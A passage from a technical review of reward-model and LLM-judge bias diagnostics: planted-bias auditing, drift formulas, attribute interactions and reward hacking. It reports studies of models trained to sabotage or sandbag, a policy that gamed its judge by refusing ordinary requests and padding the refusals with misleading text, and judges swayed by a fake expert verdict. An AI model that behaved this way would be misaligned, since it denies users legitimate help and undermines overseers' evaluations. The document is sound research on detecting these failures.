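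Recall is easier to measure than precision, because a model also has biases that nobody planted, and a diagnostic that finds one can appear to be wrong. A search by Ravuru and Srivastava shows this problem, although its known answer came from existing annotations. They looked for patterns that predict toxicity labels in online comments annotated for eight demographic identities, and found ten. Six of the patterns contained identity words and together covered every identity except "male" and "female", so recall was 75%. Counting the other four patterns as errors would give a precision of 60%. But when they edited the patterns out, they found that the classifier BERT relied on all ten, or on nine under a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time, so at least three of the four apparent errors were real biases.

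Comparing the planted scorer with an unplanted copy avoids this problem, since natural biases should appear in both.

Precision also depends on what share of the candidates are real biases. Suppose a diagnostic flags 80% of real biases and 5% of harmless attributes. If 10 of 320 candidates are real biases, it flags 8 of them and about 16 harmless attributes, for a precision of 34%. If 100 are real biases, it flags 80 of them and 11 harmless attributes, for a precision of 88%. A test with many planted biases and few harmless candidates can therefore make a diagnostic look more precise than it will be in practice.

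Success rates also depend on how successes are counted, so those from *AuditBench* and *Distill to Detect* (2026) aren't comparable. The agent in *AuditBench* submits ten guesses and succeeds if any of them is right. *Distill to Detect* accepts only one conclusion and counts partial answers as failures. If the planted preference is for owls, "the model seems to like animals" would fail.

Measuring false alarms requires clean models. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviors, which measures recall (70%) but not precision. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included two benign models alongside three trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. With only two benign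 models, though, a method that wrongly flags half of all benign models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* shows why clean models are necessary. It tested ways to make models reveal abilities they had been hiding, but these sometimes improved the performance of clean models too, so a performance gain was an unreliable sign of hiding.

### Whether planted biases are too simple

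A planted bias is often a single phrase or keyword that has the same effect everywhere, whereas a natural preference for agreement may depend on the topic, the tone and whether the user is right. Fein and colleagues removed length bias from reward models more cleanly than sycophancy. A planted "Yes, you are right." may behave more like length bias than like natural sycophancy, so a diagnostic that detects the planted phrase could still miss the natural bias.

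How a bias is planted can affect detection as much as which bias it is. *AuditBench* planted the same 14 behaviors in different ways. The agent's average success rate was 51.3% on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. The rate was 22.2% on models that had learned from example conversations and had received the stronger kind. With the most successful tool, which had a helper model write many passages for the audited model to continue, the agent succeeded 86.6% of the time on the easier group. On the harder group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat.

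Planting a bias can also leave traces that a natural bias might not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models trained on narrow subjects and compared their internal activity with that of the original models on unrelated text. The differences in activity over the first few words were enough to indicate the subject of the training. An agent given these differences identified the broad training objective more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces. A diagnostic that reads internal activity could therefore do well on planted biases by detecting traces of the narrow training. Methods that only edit responses and compare scores are less exposed to this problem.

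Research on spurious correlations gives a reason not to rely on a single test. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared benchmarks that rank methods for stopping a model from using shortcuts. One of these, Waterbirds, contains photographs in which the background helps predict the type of bird. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark, and results on the two were negatively correlated.

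Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark. Ordinary training must do worse on some groups of examples than on others, the benchmark must give different methods different scores, and it must agree with similar benchmarks. To define "similar", they measure how much the spurious correlation adds to the difficulty of the task:

$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{correct labels in the worst group} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{correct labels in the worst group} \mid \text{ordinary model})}.$$

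The reweighted model is trained with more weight on examples from small groups, which makes the shortcut less useful. A high $K$ means the shortcut is a large part of the difficulty. $K$ is 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, so the two benchmarks apparently test different things. The ImageNetBG benchmark met none of the requirements. MultiNLI met the first two but did not agree more with similar benchmarks than with dissimilar ones.

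These benchmarks test repairs, mostly on images, so they are only indirect evidence about reward model diagnostics, but the same requirements apply. The reward model must learn the planted bias from ordinary preference training, the test must distinguish a good diagnostic from a poor one, and similar planted biases should produce similar rankings of diagnostics. Ten trials per setting are usually too few to distinguish good diagnostics from poor ones. Nobody has yet shown that rankings are consistent across similar planted biases in reward models, so a high score on one planted bias is weak evidence about other kinds.

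### What a successful repair proves

Researchers also support a diagnosis by retraining the reward model and showing that the bias shrinks. He et al. and Bharadwaj et al. retrained on data in which they had added the suspected attribute to rejected responses. This lowers the attribute's score whether or not the model had overvalued it, so the drop shows that the training worked but doesn't confirm the diagnosis. If the original effect was zero, the retrained model may start to penalize the attribute.

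Improvement on a separate benchmark is better evidence, but it can have other causes. Ordinary preference data, for example, produced most of the gain that He and colleagues measured on RewardHackBench. In Ravuru and Srivastava's work on toxic comments, a poor diagnosis led to a good repair. They rebalanced training using the patterns from different searches, then measured BERT's accuracy on the worst of 16 groups, which were the toxic and non-toxic comments about each identity. Worst-group accuracy was 59.0% without any repair.

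With one retraining method, their search raised this to 71.8%, compared with 68.2% for the best simpler search. With another, their search reached 66.0%, while ten words chosen by simple word statistics reached 69.3%. Those ten words were all insults and covered none of the eight identities. Retraining can therefore improve the benchmark score even when the chosen words cover none of the groups it measures, and the choice of retraining method can change which search looks better.

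A useful control is to retrain the model to ignore an attribute that, according to the diagnostic, it does not rely on. Ravuru and Srivastava did this with movie reviews, using patterns that predicted the label but that the classifier did not rely on. Its accuracy was 92.07% before retraining and 91.85% or 92.04% after, depending on the method. This is consistent with the diagnosis but only weakly supports it. The test reviews probably contained the same patterns as the training reviews, so accuracy would not have risen much even if retraining had removed a shortcut.

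Planted biases allow a stronger test because researchers can compare the repaired model with an oracle that never had the bias. Ng and colleagues' repair kept performance within 0.05 of the oracle's in the "Yes, you are right." experiment and raised the worst accuracy from 47% to 63%. The researchers had to tell their method which attribute to remove, so the result validates the repair but not a search for the bias. To test a diagnosis, they could run the same repair on the attribute that a search reports and on several irrelevant ones, then check whether only the repair for the reported attribute brings the model close to the oracle.

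## Whether a measured bias predicts what training will do

A diagnostic can measure an attribute effect correctly but predict drift poorly, where drift is the change in how often the attribute appears in a policy's responses after optimization. For example, triple spaces between words often raise Skywork-V2-8B's scores, but Wang and colleagues found them in 0.0% of sampled responses, so training would have almost nothing to reinforce. Other attributes can spread even though the reward model gives them no points. Shapira and colleagues developed a theorem to explain sycophancy, but it applies to any attribute and covers both cases.

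### Drift as a covariance

Recall that the ideal solution to KL-penalized training multiplies each response's base probability by $e^{\beta r}$, where a larger $\beta$ means more pressure, and divides by a constant $Z$ to keep the total at one. Let $A(y)$ be 1 if a response has the attribute and 0 if not. Then the attribute's share of the base policy's responses is $\mathbb{E}[A]$, and its share after optimization is $\mathbb{E}[A\,e^{\beta r}]/Z$, where both averages are over the base policy's responses to one prompt. Since $Z = \mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}]$, subtracting the first share from the second gives

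$$\text{drift} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[A\,e^{\beta r}] - \mathbb{E}[A]\,\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}]}{Z} = \frac{\text{Cov}\big(A,\,e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}.$$

The covariance is positive if responses with the attribute have a higher average $e^{\beta r}$ than responses without it. Overall drift is the per-prompt drift averaged over prompts. Training doesn't change which prompts the policy receives, so an attribute doesn't become more frequent just because it is common on prompts where every answer scores well.

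When $\beta$ is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, and the formula simplifies. If a share $p$ of the base policy's responses have the attribute, and $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ are the average scores with and without it, then

$$\text{drift} \approx \beta\,\text{Cov}(A, r) = \beta\,p(1-p)\,(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0).$$

The last factor is the difference in means. Confounding makes it a poor measure of the attribute's effect, but it is the right measure for forecasting drift because optimization acts on the whole difference, whatever caused it. OpenAI's comparison of outputs with and without goblins was therefore well suited to explaining why goblins spread, even though it couldn't isolate the effect of the word.

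Best-of-N selection has its own version. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher than $y$. A response wins if the other $N-1$ draws all score no higher, which has probability $U(y)^{N-1}$, and any of the $N$ draws could be the winner. Leaving ties aside, this gives

$$\text{drift} = N\,\text{Cov}\big(A,\,U^{N-1}\big).$$

In the first section's example, drawing four answers and keeping the highest-scoring one raised the share of the top-scoring kind from 10% to 34%. That share would be the same whether those answers led by 0.1 points or by 10, because the selection depends only on the ranking.

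### Two examples at the same pressure

The table applies the exact formula with $\beta = 1$. In each case, a single property adds one point to the score, and nothing else affects it.

| Attribute | Attribute effect | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns the point, common | +1 | 20% | 40% |
| Earns the point, rare | +1 | 0.1% | 0.27% |
| Only accompanies the property that earns it | 0 | 50% | 64% |

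In the first two rows, optimization multiplies the odds of the attribute by $e$, or about 2.7. The common attribute's odds rise from 1:4 to 2.7:4, which increases its frequency by 20 percentage points. The rare attribute also becomes 2.7 times as common, but its frequency increases by less than a fifth of a point, which few users would notice.

In the last row, the valuable property appears in 80% of responses with the attribute and 20% of those without it. The average of $e^{r}$ is $0.8e + 0.2 = 2.37$ with the attribute and $0.2e + 0.8 = 1.34$ without it. Since the two groups started out equal in size, the attribute's new share is $2.37/(2.37+1.34)$, or 64%. A perfect counterfactual test would measure zero effect on every response, yet the attribute's share rises by 14 percentage points, far more than that of the rare attribute that adds a full point to the reward.

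Causal effect and drift are therefore different quantities. The attribute effect shows what the reward model responds to, which a developer needs to know to repair it. The covariance predicts what a particular policy will do more often after optimization against that reward model on a particular set of prompts. A developer can estimate the covariance without rewriting any responses, by sampling many responses to each prompt from the base policy, scoring them and labeling the attribute. Neither the effect nor the covariance can be calculated from the other without knowing how common the attribute is and what accompanies it.

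The distinction also matters for prevention. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that stops an attribute from becoming more common, where "smallest" means that the resulting policy stays as close as possible to the one that ordinary training would produce. If $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ with and without the attribute, the change is to subtract

$$\lambda = \max\Big(0,\ \tfrac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big)$$

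from the score of every response that has it. They propose this for responses that agree with a user's false belief. For the attributes in the first two rows, $\lambda$ is 1, which cancels the attribute effect exactly. In the last row it is 0.57, although there is no effect to cancel. A reward model with that correction would hold the attribute at 50%, but it would also fail a counterfactual test, because it would now take 0.57 points off a response for an attribute that makes no difference to its quality.

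### Reward gaps and sycophancy

To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user either suggests a wrong answer or objects to the assistant's first answer and asks, "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they sampled 64 responses under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored the responses. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the responses meant to support the user had the higher average score. This share was similar for all three models and slightly higher when the user objected than when the user suggested a wrong answer.

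They then divided the prompts by the sign of this gap and ran best-of-N selection on responses from a different policy, which was not instructed to agree or correct. Sycophancy rose with $N$ on prompts where agreement had the higher average and fell on prompts where correction did.

The same reward model measured the gap and selected the responses, so the two results were almost guaranteed to match to some degree. The result is still informative because a gap measured on one model's instructed answers predicted the direction of drift in another model's ordinary answers. The experiment doesn't establish that the reward models reward agreement itself, because the two instructions also produced different styles, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't control for length or sentiment. This weakens the forecast only if the policy's own agreeable answers lack the style of the instructed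 ones.

They also found more sycophancy in a publicly available policy trained with reinforcement learning than in the version it started from. Sycophancy can increase even if correction scores higher than agreement on most prompts, because overall drift depends on the size of each score gap and on how often the policy already agrees. If the policy nearly always corrects a certain mistake, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero, where $p$ is the probability of agreeing, so rewarding agreement on that prompt has little effect.

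The skew does not reliably predict whether training will make agreement more or less common, because it ignores the size of each score difference. If agreeing responses scored slightly higher in most comparisons and much lower in the rest, their average score could be lower, and weak KL-penalized training would then make agreement less common.

### A keyword that spread against the scorers' preference

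Hahm and colleagues provide the clearest experimental case of drift without a matching preference. Their policy tended to mention "AI" in its better answers. Their own reward model had learned to favor the keyword, so its spread under that model was expected. With best-of-N selection, the share of responses containing "AI" rose from 20% to 60% as $N$ went from 1 to 16. Reinforcement learning raised it from 19% to nearly 100%.

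They then replaced that reward model with four others that had no connection to the policy, including SARM, the reward model with a built-in sparse autoencoder. In matched pairs with similar content, all four usually preferred the version without the keyword. But among the policy's own responses, all four gave higher average scores to those that contained it.

| Reward model | Share of matched pairs in which the keyword version won | Score difference in matched pairs | Score difference among the policy's responses |
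|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 24.2% | −4.52 | +31.1 |
| SARM | 13.8% | −0.03 | +0.09 |
| URM | 12.9% | −1.57 | +6.54 |
| QRM | 30.3% | −0.36 | +1.02 |

Best-of-N selection made the keyword more common with all of them. The matched pairs gave the correct sign for the attribute effect, but the drift went in the opposite direction, so a developer who had run only the counterfactual test would have expected the keyword to become rarer.

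Hahm and colleagues tested the opposite combination, a biased reward model and a policy in which the keyword doesn't accompany quality, using two ordinary models. The table gives the results for one of them, Qwen3-4B. The bottom right result is from reinforcement learning and the others are from best-of-N, so only its direction can be compared with theirs, not its size.

| | Policy whose better answers mention "AI" | Ordinary policy |
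|---|---|---|
| Reward model disfavors the keyword | Rises with all four models | Falls from 15.6% to 13.4% |
| Reward model favors the keyword | Rises from 20% to 60% | Rises from 10.0% to 21.4% |

Either cause was enough to make the keyword spread, and with neither, it became slightly less common. Even when answers with the keyword were only slightly better, its share rose from 11.0% to 33.2%. It didn't rise when quality was about equal.

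The researchers deliberately linked the keyword to quality. In the main experiment, the answers without it were meant to be unhelpful and harmful, which explains the huge gap in Skywork's scores. The researchers also tested political slogans and brand names, but they leave open whether ordinary training produces a similar link for these. Length and formatting are normally linked to quality, though less strongly.

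### The history of length

Length was the first attribute whose drift researchers studied closely. Papers from 2020 onward had noted that responses grew longer during reinforcement learning from human feedback, but mostly treated this as a quirk of the training algorithm. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced it mainly to the reward models. In its experiments with 7-billion-parameter policies, average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens with WebGPT (human votes on answers to general questions), from 203 to 257 with Stack (upvotes on technical answers) and from 59 to 94 with RLCD (machine-generated preferences in conversations).

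"A Long Way to Go" measured how much of the reward gain from training was associated with length. It sorted responses into groups 20 tokens wide and measured the gain within each group. Gains at constant length made up 2% of the total on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few responses from before and after training had similar lengths. It was 15% with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together.

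These figures don't show that length caused the rest of the gain, because the grouping doesn't separate length from whatever comes with it, such as extra facts. They are therefore compatible with the much smaller length effects that Reber and colleagues later found by rewriting responses.

Singhal and colleagues also changed the preference data and retrained. In the "balanced" data, for each difference in length, the longer response won as often as the shorter one. "Random pairs" added comparisons in which the rejected response was written for a different prompt. The table shows the correlation between length and score among eight responses to the same prompt.

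| Dataset and initial length | Preference data | Correlation of length and score | Length after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack, 203 tokens | Original | 0.55 | 257 |
| Stack, 203 tokens | Balanced | −0.09 | 148 |
| RLCD, 59 tokens | Original | 0.67 | 94 |
| RLCD, 59 tokens | Balanced | 0.62 | 82 |
| RLCD, 59 tokens | Random pairs | 0.43 | 112 |

The sign of the correlation matches the direction of drift in every row, as the theorem would suggest. The size of the correlation is a poor predictor of the amount of drift, since the lowest correlation on RLCD came with the longest responses. Chance variation between training runs may explain some of this mismatch. The correlation also leaves out how much the scores vary, which the covariance includes.

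Another experiment, by Singhal and colleagues, shows the limits of the theory more plainly. They replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Simulated annotators preferred the resulting WebGPT policy to the original 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model. Quality, or at least what these annotators liked, had improved even though the formula did not reward it. A correlation between length and quality in the base policy does not seem to explain the gain, because choosing the longest of eight base responses produced even longer answers that won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty steered training toward longer answers that were also descriptive rather than repetitive. The ideal solution reweights responses one by one, so it does not account for real training updating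 a network that generalizes from one response to others.

### Why rare biases may never be learned

Under the ideal solution, one extra point of reward multiplies an attribute's odds by $e^{\beta}$, however rare the attribute is. In practice, training can reinforce only what the policy produces. An attribute that appears once in a million responses has about a 90% chance of never appearing in a training run that samples 100,000. Best-of-N selection can make an attribute at most $N$ times as common, so with $N = 16$, an attribute that starts at 0.1% cannot exceed 1.6%.

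Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, measured how much of a planted preference carries over from the reward model to the model trained with it. They put a rare marker in some documents and gave favorable feedback when answers about those documents contained an odd pattern, such as a string of emojis. These examples made up 1% of the training data in the main tests. On two datasets, the reward model scored the pattern 0.48 and 0.53 points higher when the marker was present. After reinforcement learning, the marker raised the pattern's log-probability by only about 0.08 and 0.12, making it roughly 8% and 13% more likely. When the planted examples made up less than 0.1% of the data, the signal disappeared.

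They conclude that the policy reflects about 17% to 23% of the reward model's preference and call reinforcement learning a "lossy transmission process." But that ratio divides log-probability by reward points, and in the ideal solution one point of reward adds roughly $\beta$ to the log-probability. We would expect a ratio near 0.2 if $\beta$ were 0.2, so much of the apparent loss may be weak optimization. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives the same formula for relative odds and stresses that the total rise in a property depends on the full distribution of responses, so it has to be measured.

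### What strong or repeated optimization changes

More pressure can make up for rarity. For the attribute that earns one point and starts at 0.1%, the ideal solution gives these shares:

| Pressure $\beta$ | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share after optimization | 0.27% | 2.0% | 13% | 52% | 96% |

As optimization increases, the bias grows slowly at first and then suddenly, so a developer who finds nothing unusual in a lightly optimized policy hasn't ruled out the bias under stronger optimization.

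Repeating training with the same reward model has the same effect as raising $\beta$ if each round takes the previous round's policy as its new base. The KL penalty then no longer holds the policy near the original one. Each round multiplies the odds by $e^{\beta}$ again, so seven rounds at $\beta = 1$ equal one round at $\beta = 7$.

Retraining the reward model between rounds can reverse this. In each of five rounds, Hahm and colleagues added new comparisons from the optimized policy, then restarted the policy from its original version. By the fifth round, both responses contained "AI" in 65% of the comparisons, up from 3%. Such comparisons carry no information about the keyword, and its spread slowed sharply. Quality also improved more slowly, because it was still linked to the keyword in the policy's responses.

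A policy may also begin to show a rare attribute for reasons other than the reward that attribute earns. Anthropic tested a model of the kind used in the auditing game. The model had practiced exploiting only some of its fictional reward model biases, but direct preference optimization made it exploit both those biases and five held-out ones more often. A forecast that considers each attribute separately, based on how often it appeared before training, could miss this generalization.

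High pressure can reverse the direction of drift, because $e^{\beta r}$ gives more weight to the highest scores as $\beta$ grows. In an example adapted from Shapira and colleagues, half of a policy's responses agree with a user's false claim and score 1. Of the responses that correct the user, 95% score 0 and 5% are excellent and score 3. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.15. At $\beta = 1$, its share of responses rises from 50% to 58%. At $\beta = 2$, it falls to 26%, because the excellent corrections now receive most of the weight.

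The effect of a measured bias on training also depends on how developers convert scores into rewards. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used a network that predicts whether a mathematical solution will turn out to be correct as the only source of reward. Among solutions to the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones scored lower, with a correlation of −0.43. With the raw score as the reward and no KL penalty, the policy stopped reasoning and gave short answers. In this case, the bias measured with correctness held fixed predicted the drift. When the researchers subtracted an estimate of the length bias, the policy still exploited whatever dependence on length remained, in either direction. They then gave a reward of 1 to every corrected score above a threshold and 0 to the rest. Small differences in length no longer changed the reward among scores on the same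 side of the threshold, and the exploitation stopped.

A forecast made before training therefore needs updating. Shapira and colleagues prove that, at any pressure $\beta$, the rate at which an attribute's share changes with $\beta$ equals the covariance between the attribute and the score under the policy at that pressure. A developer can sample from the policy at several points during training and recalculate the covariance each time. An attribute that was too rare to matter at the start will show up in those samples once it begins to spread, provided someone labels it or reads enough responses to notice it.

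## Failures that one-attribute tests do not see

A developer can track an attribute's spread during training only if they know what to label. Nearly all the methods described so far also require someone to name a property, and they change or measure one property at a time. A reward model can pass every such test and still reward bad responses, because two properties may raise the score only when they occur together, or the property that matters may have no obvious name.

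### Attributes that matter only together

Suppose that 20% of a policy's responses have a confident tone and 20% quote a named expert, and that neither makes the other more likely. A reward model gives these average scores:

| | No quotation | Quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain tone | 0 | −1 |
| Confident tone | −1 | 3 |

Adding a quotation lowers the score by 1 in the 80% of responses with a plain tone and raises it by 4 in the other 20%. The average effect is $0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 4 = 0$, and the same calculation gives zero for tone, so even a perfect rewriter would find no average effect of either attribute. Responses with and without a quotation also have the same mean score, −0.2, so the approximation for weak optimization predicts no drift. But at $\beta = 1$, the ideal solution raises the share of responses with both attributes from 4% to 51%.

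To find this, a researcher can write all four versions of each response and calculate

$$\text{interaction} = \big[r(1,1) - r(0,1)\big] - \big[r(1,0) - r(0,0)\big],$$

where the two numbers in each bracket show whether the quotation and the confident tone are present. Here it is 4 − (−1) = 5. If each score is equally noisy, this takes about four times as many scored responses as measuring one attribute equally precisely. The number of combinations is a bigger problem. *Inside the Unfair Judge* used 4,500 questions and edited the answers in two directions for each of seven biases, which made 63,000 edited answers. Testing every pair of those biases in the same way would take 378,000, and every set of three would take 1.26 million.

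*BiAxisBias* (2026), a study of bias in language models' own choices, notes that changing one factor at a time does not identify interactions. Its full grid of four factors had 24 combinations and required 33,600 responses from seven models. The largest two-way interaction was about six times as strong in one model as in another. However, some crossed tests find no clear interaction. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) varied both a text's labeled source and its actual source. After the researchers excluded two judges that discriminated poorly, the label effect on the average rating was 0.47, and the interaction was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero.

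An easier first step is to split the results of an existing one-attribute test by the other attributes. In the invented example, adding a quotation would have an effect of −1 in plain responses and +4 in confident ones. This requires no new text, but only about 20 of 100 pairs would have the confident tone, and confident responses may differ from plain ones in other ways.

Evidence for interactions inside real reward models is mostly indirect. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduced RewardHackBench, the benchmark that He and colleagues used to test their retrained reward model. Its 1,203 pairs each contain a good response and a "hacked" one, and together cover 13 kinds of fault. For 784 pairs about law, policy and compliance, GPT-5-mini added one fault to a good response while keeping its length and structure, and law students reviewed the results. Eight reward models preferred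 the good response in 68% to 84% of the held-out pairs, but one of them, GRM-Llama-3.2, did so only 21% of the time when the fault was the removal of appropriate caveats.

The paper's repair method is also called HARVE. For each reward model, the researchers took pairs that had fooled it, from the kinds of fault it handled worst, and averaged the difference in internal activity between the hacked and good responses. They then removed the direction of this average difference from the weights of the final layer. To find out what the direction contained, they also tried removing only general style, such as elaboration and polish, or only the rest of the direction. The table gives the change in the percentage of targeted pairs ranked correctly.

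| Reward model | Style removed | Remainder removed | Whole direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight | −0.8 | +5.3 | +16.7 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 (0.6 billion parameters) | −4.0 | +6.0 | +27.9 |
| InternLM2 (20 billion parameters) | +0.4 | +8.3 | +8.7 |

The result is compatible with Liu and colleagues' conclusion that reward hacking comes from directions that interact, but doesn't establish it, because rankings can change this way even when the score is a plain sum. Suppose a hacked answer gains 0.6 points from style and 0.8 from its particular fault, but loses 0.5 for poor content, so it leads by 0.9. Removing either gain leaves it ahead, by 0.3 or 0.1, while removing both puts it 0.5 behind. Each repair appears useless on its own, even though the effects don't interact. In the larger InternLM2 model, the separate improvements add up to the joint one.

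The final layer is linear, so any real interaction between attributes of the text must arise in earlier layers, which HARVE doesn't edit. A direct test would combine two of the benchmark's faults in one response and compare that response with versions that have each fault alone. Someone would also have to train a policy to see whether it exploits the combination, and the paper did not train one.

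### Preferences that are hard to name

If answers are only one token long, researchers can score every possible answer without choosing attributes in advance. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* did this for ten reward models, scoring every token in each model's vocabulary as a response to a prompt that asked for the greatest thing ever in one word. The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

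Words with positive associations scored higher, as they should. A test of positive sentiment would have found this preference and little else. The full rankings also showed that common words tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers adjusted for sentiment, this tendency was still significant in five of the ten models when the question asked for the greatest thing ever, and in eight when it asked for the worst. Some answers, including "depends", "impossible" and the obscure word "sonder", scored well as both the best and the worst thing, which a test with only one wording of the question would not have shown.

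The most worrying result was that some models gave words for minority groups some of their lowest scores. The researchers compared the scores with votes from a website where people rank more than 7,000 things, people and concepts. Voters ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. The researchers suggest that such terms appear disproportionately in the rejected responses of safety training data. The voters weren't a representative sample, but the gap is too large to ignore. A developer could now test the attribute "mentions a minority group" in full-length answers, where the context would show whether a low score is justified.

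Scoring every possible answer becomes impractical at two tokens, since a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion pairs. For longer answers, the researchers used an optimization method to search for high- and low-scoring strings. Many of the high-scoring strings were ungrammatical and contained emojis, so a policy that stays close to ordinary language is unlikely to produce them. One-word answers are also unusual in practice, and the paper does not establish how these preferences affect training.

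Grouping words into categories can sometimes make a ranking of thousands of words easier to interpret. Christian and colleagues used a list of words that experts had coded as relating either to individual goals, such as "success", or to relationships, such as "friends". Across 27 positively worded prompts, reward models built on Llama ranked the goal words higher than models built on Gemma did, and ranked the relationship words lower. The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of the pretrained models, before any preference training.

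Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search for full-length responses that the reward model scores wrongly, again without naming attributes. Their method, REFORM, starts with a policy that normally writes good responses. At each step, it considers the five most likely next tokens and tends to choose those that the reward model scores lowest. If the finished response is still good but scores below a bad one, the reward model has made a mistake. A similar search starts with a policy trained to write bad responses and looks for ones that score high.

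The REFORM paper compares its method with random edits and with the attribute-based rewriting of Jiang and colleagues. All three methods found bad responses that scored too high. Only REFORM did well at finding good responses that scored too low, probably because the other two methods don't use the reward model to choose their edits. Each method was run only once per example, so the attribute-based method might have found more with repeated sampling.

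In one REFORM example, a user asked for help with a cyberattack on a financial institution. A refusal with erratic capital letters and misspellings scored −1.21, while two answers that complied scored 3.28 and 2.08. The ranking is clearly wrong, but either the spelling or the refusal itself could be the reason, especially since the preference data had marked one of the harmful answers as "chosen". Scoring the same refusal with normal spelling would separate these explanations. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that REFORM finds failures but not their causes.

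The search also takes more computation than rewriting. With five options per token, a 200-token answer requires about 1,000 reward scores, whereas a rewritten answer needs one. With ten or more options, the search found more overrated bad responses, but the text was less readable. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check that good answers were still good, so people would need to read a sample in case those models made the same mistakes as the reward model. The most practical use of REFORM may be to collect failures, look for what they have in common and then test that property by rewriting.

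### Responses that only a trained policy writes

Most diagnostics use responses from an ordinary model, with or without small edits. Training a policy against the reward model's score can spread rare attributes, as the last section described. It can also produce a whole style of response that resembles none of the test responses and that nobody thought to include.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show how much a fixed test set can miss. They trained smaller judges to reproduce the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, which served as the reference standard. The two judges were almost equally good when measured by agreement with the reference on held-out responses, where 100 is perfect: a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored directly reached 87.8, and an 8-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first reached 89.3.

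When policies were trained against the direct judges, their training scores rose toward the maximum, but the reference judge's scores eventually fell. With the reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores rose as well, slowly at first and then much faster after about 700 to 1,000 training steps. The policy the researchers examined most closely got high scores by refusing ordinary requests and surrounding the refusals with text that misled the judge. The researchers inspected more than 100 responses and found this strategy in all of them.

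The policy also fooled the reference judge, and several changes to the judge's prompt did not fix this. On the creative writing part of a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's responses to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. A second judge would therefore not have revealed the failure. Policies trained from two other base models scored lower on that benchmark, so the outcome depends on the policy as well as the judge.

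An ordinary counterfactual test would probably have missed this strategy. A rewriter starts with a helpful answer and changes as little as possible, but these responses combined a refusal with several misleading additions, each of which might have had little effect by itself.

Evaluators can find such failures by training a policy against the scorer, collecting its responses at several points during training, and having people read them before running the usual tests on whatever looks suspicious. In this study, a run of 1,200 steps with a reasoning judge used 64 A100 processors for around 120 hours. Stopping at 500 steps would have used less than half the compute but would probably not have revealed the strategy. Reward-guided searches such as REFORM need less compute, but their outputs stay close to what the starting policy is likely to write.

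### Judges that reason and transcripts of agents

Reasoning doesn't remove the biases that simpler judges have. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), asking for reasoning before the verdict reduced a measure of style bias from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) added invented citations to answers, and about 30% of verdicts changed for every generative judge, including Anthropic's Opus with extended reasoning. Counting only the edited answers whose substance GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5 both considered unchanged shifted the results by at most a few percentage points. This check isn't fully independent, because GPT-5.6 and Opus were also among the judges tested.

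A reasoning judge can also give different verdicts when it reads the same text twice. If an edit reverses 12% of verdicts but rerunning the judge on the same text reverses 9%, only about 3 percentage points are a net effect of the edit. Measuring that baseline is straightforward but takes a lot of computation. The 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge in the training study wrote an average of 982 tokens of reasoning per verdict. At that rate, judging both versions in 100 counterfactual pairs ten times each would take about two million tokens.

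The problem is harder when the judge evaluates an agent, a language model that uses tools such as a browser or a database to carry out a task. The judge reads a transcript of the agent's actions and their results, and may have tools to check the outcome itself. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, falsely told such judges, in one sentence, that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached a verdict. This reversed up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, even though the judge could check the facts. In 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals by two Claude judges, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the supposed expert verdict.

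Brown and colleagues compared the majority of three verdicts with the note to the majority of three without it, and attributed any change to the note. That is slightly too strong, because the majority can also change by chance. If a judge has a 70% chance of deciding a case correctly, the majority of three verdicts is correct 78% of the time, so repeating the test without the note would reverse 22% of its correct majorities. Another three verdicts without the note would measure this baseline and increase the number of verdicts per case from six to nine.

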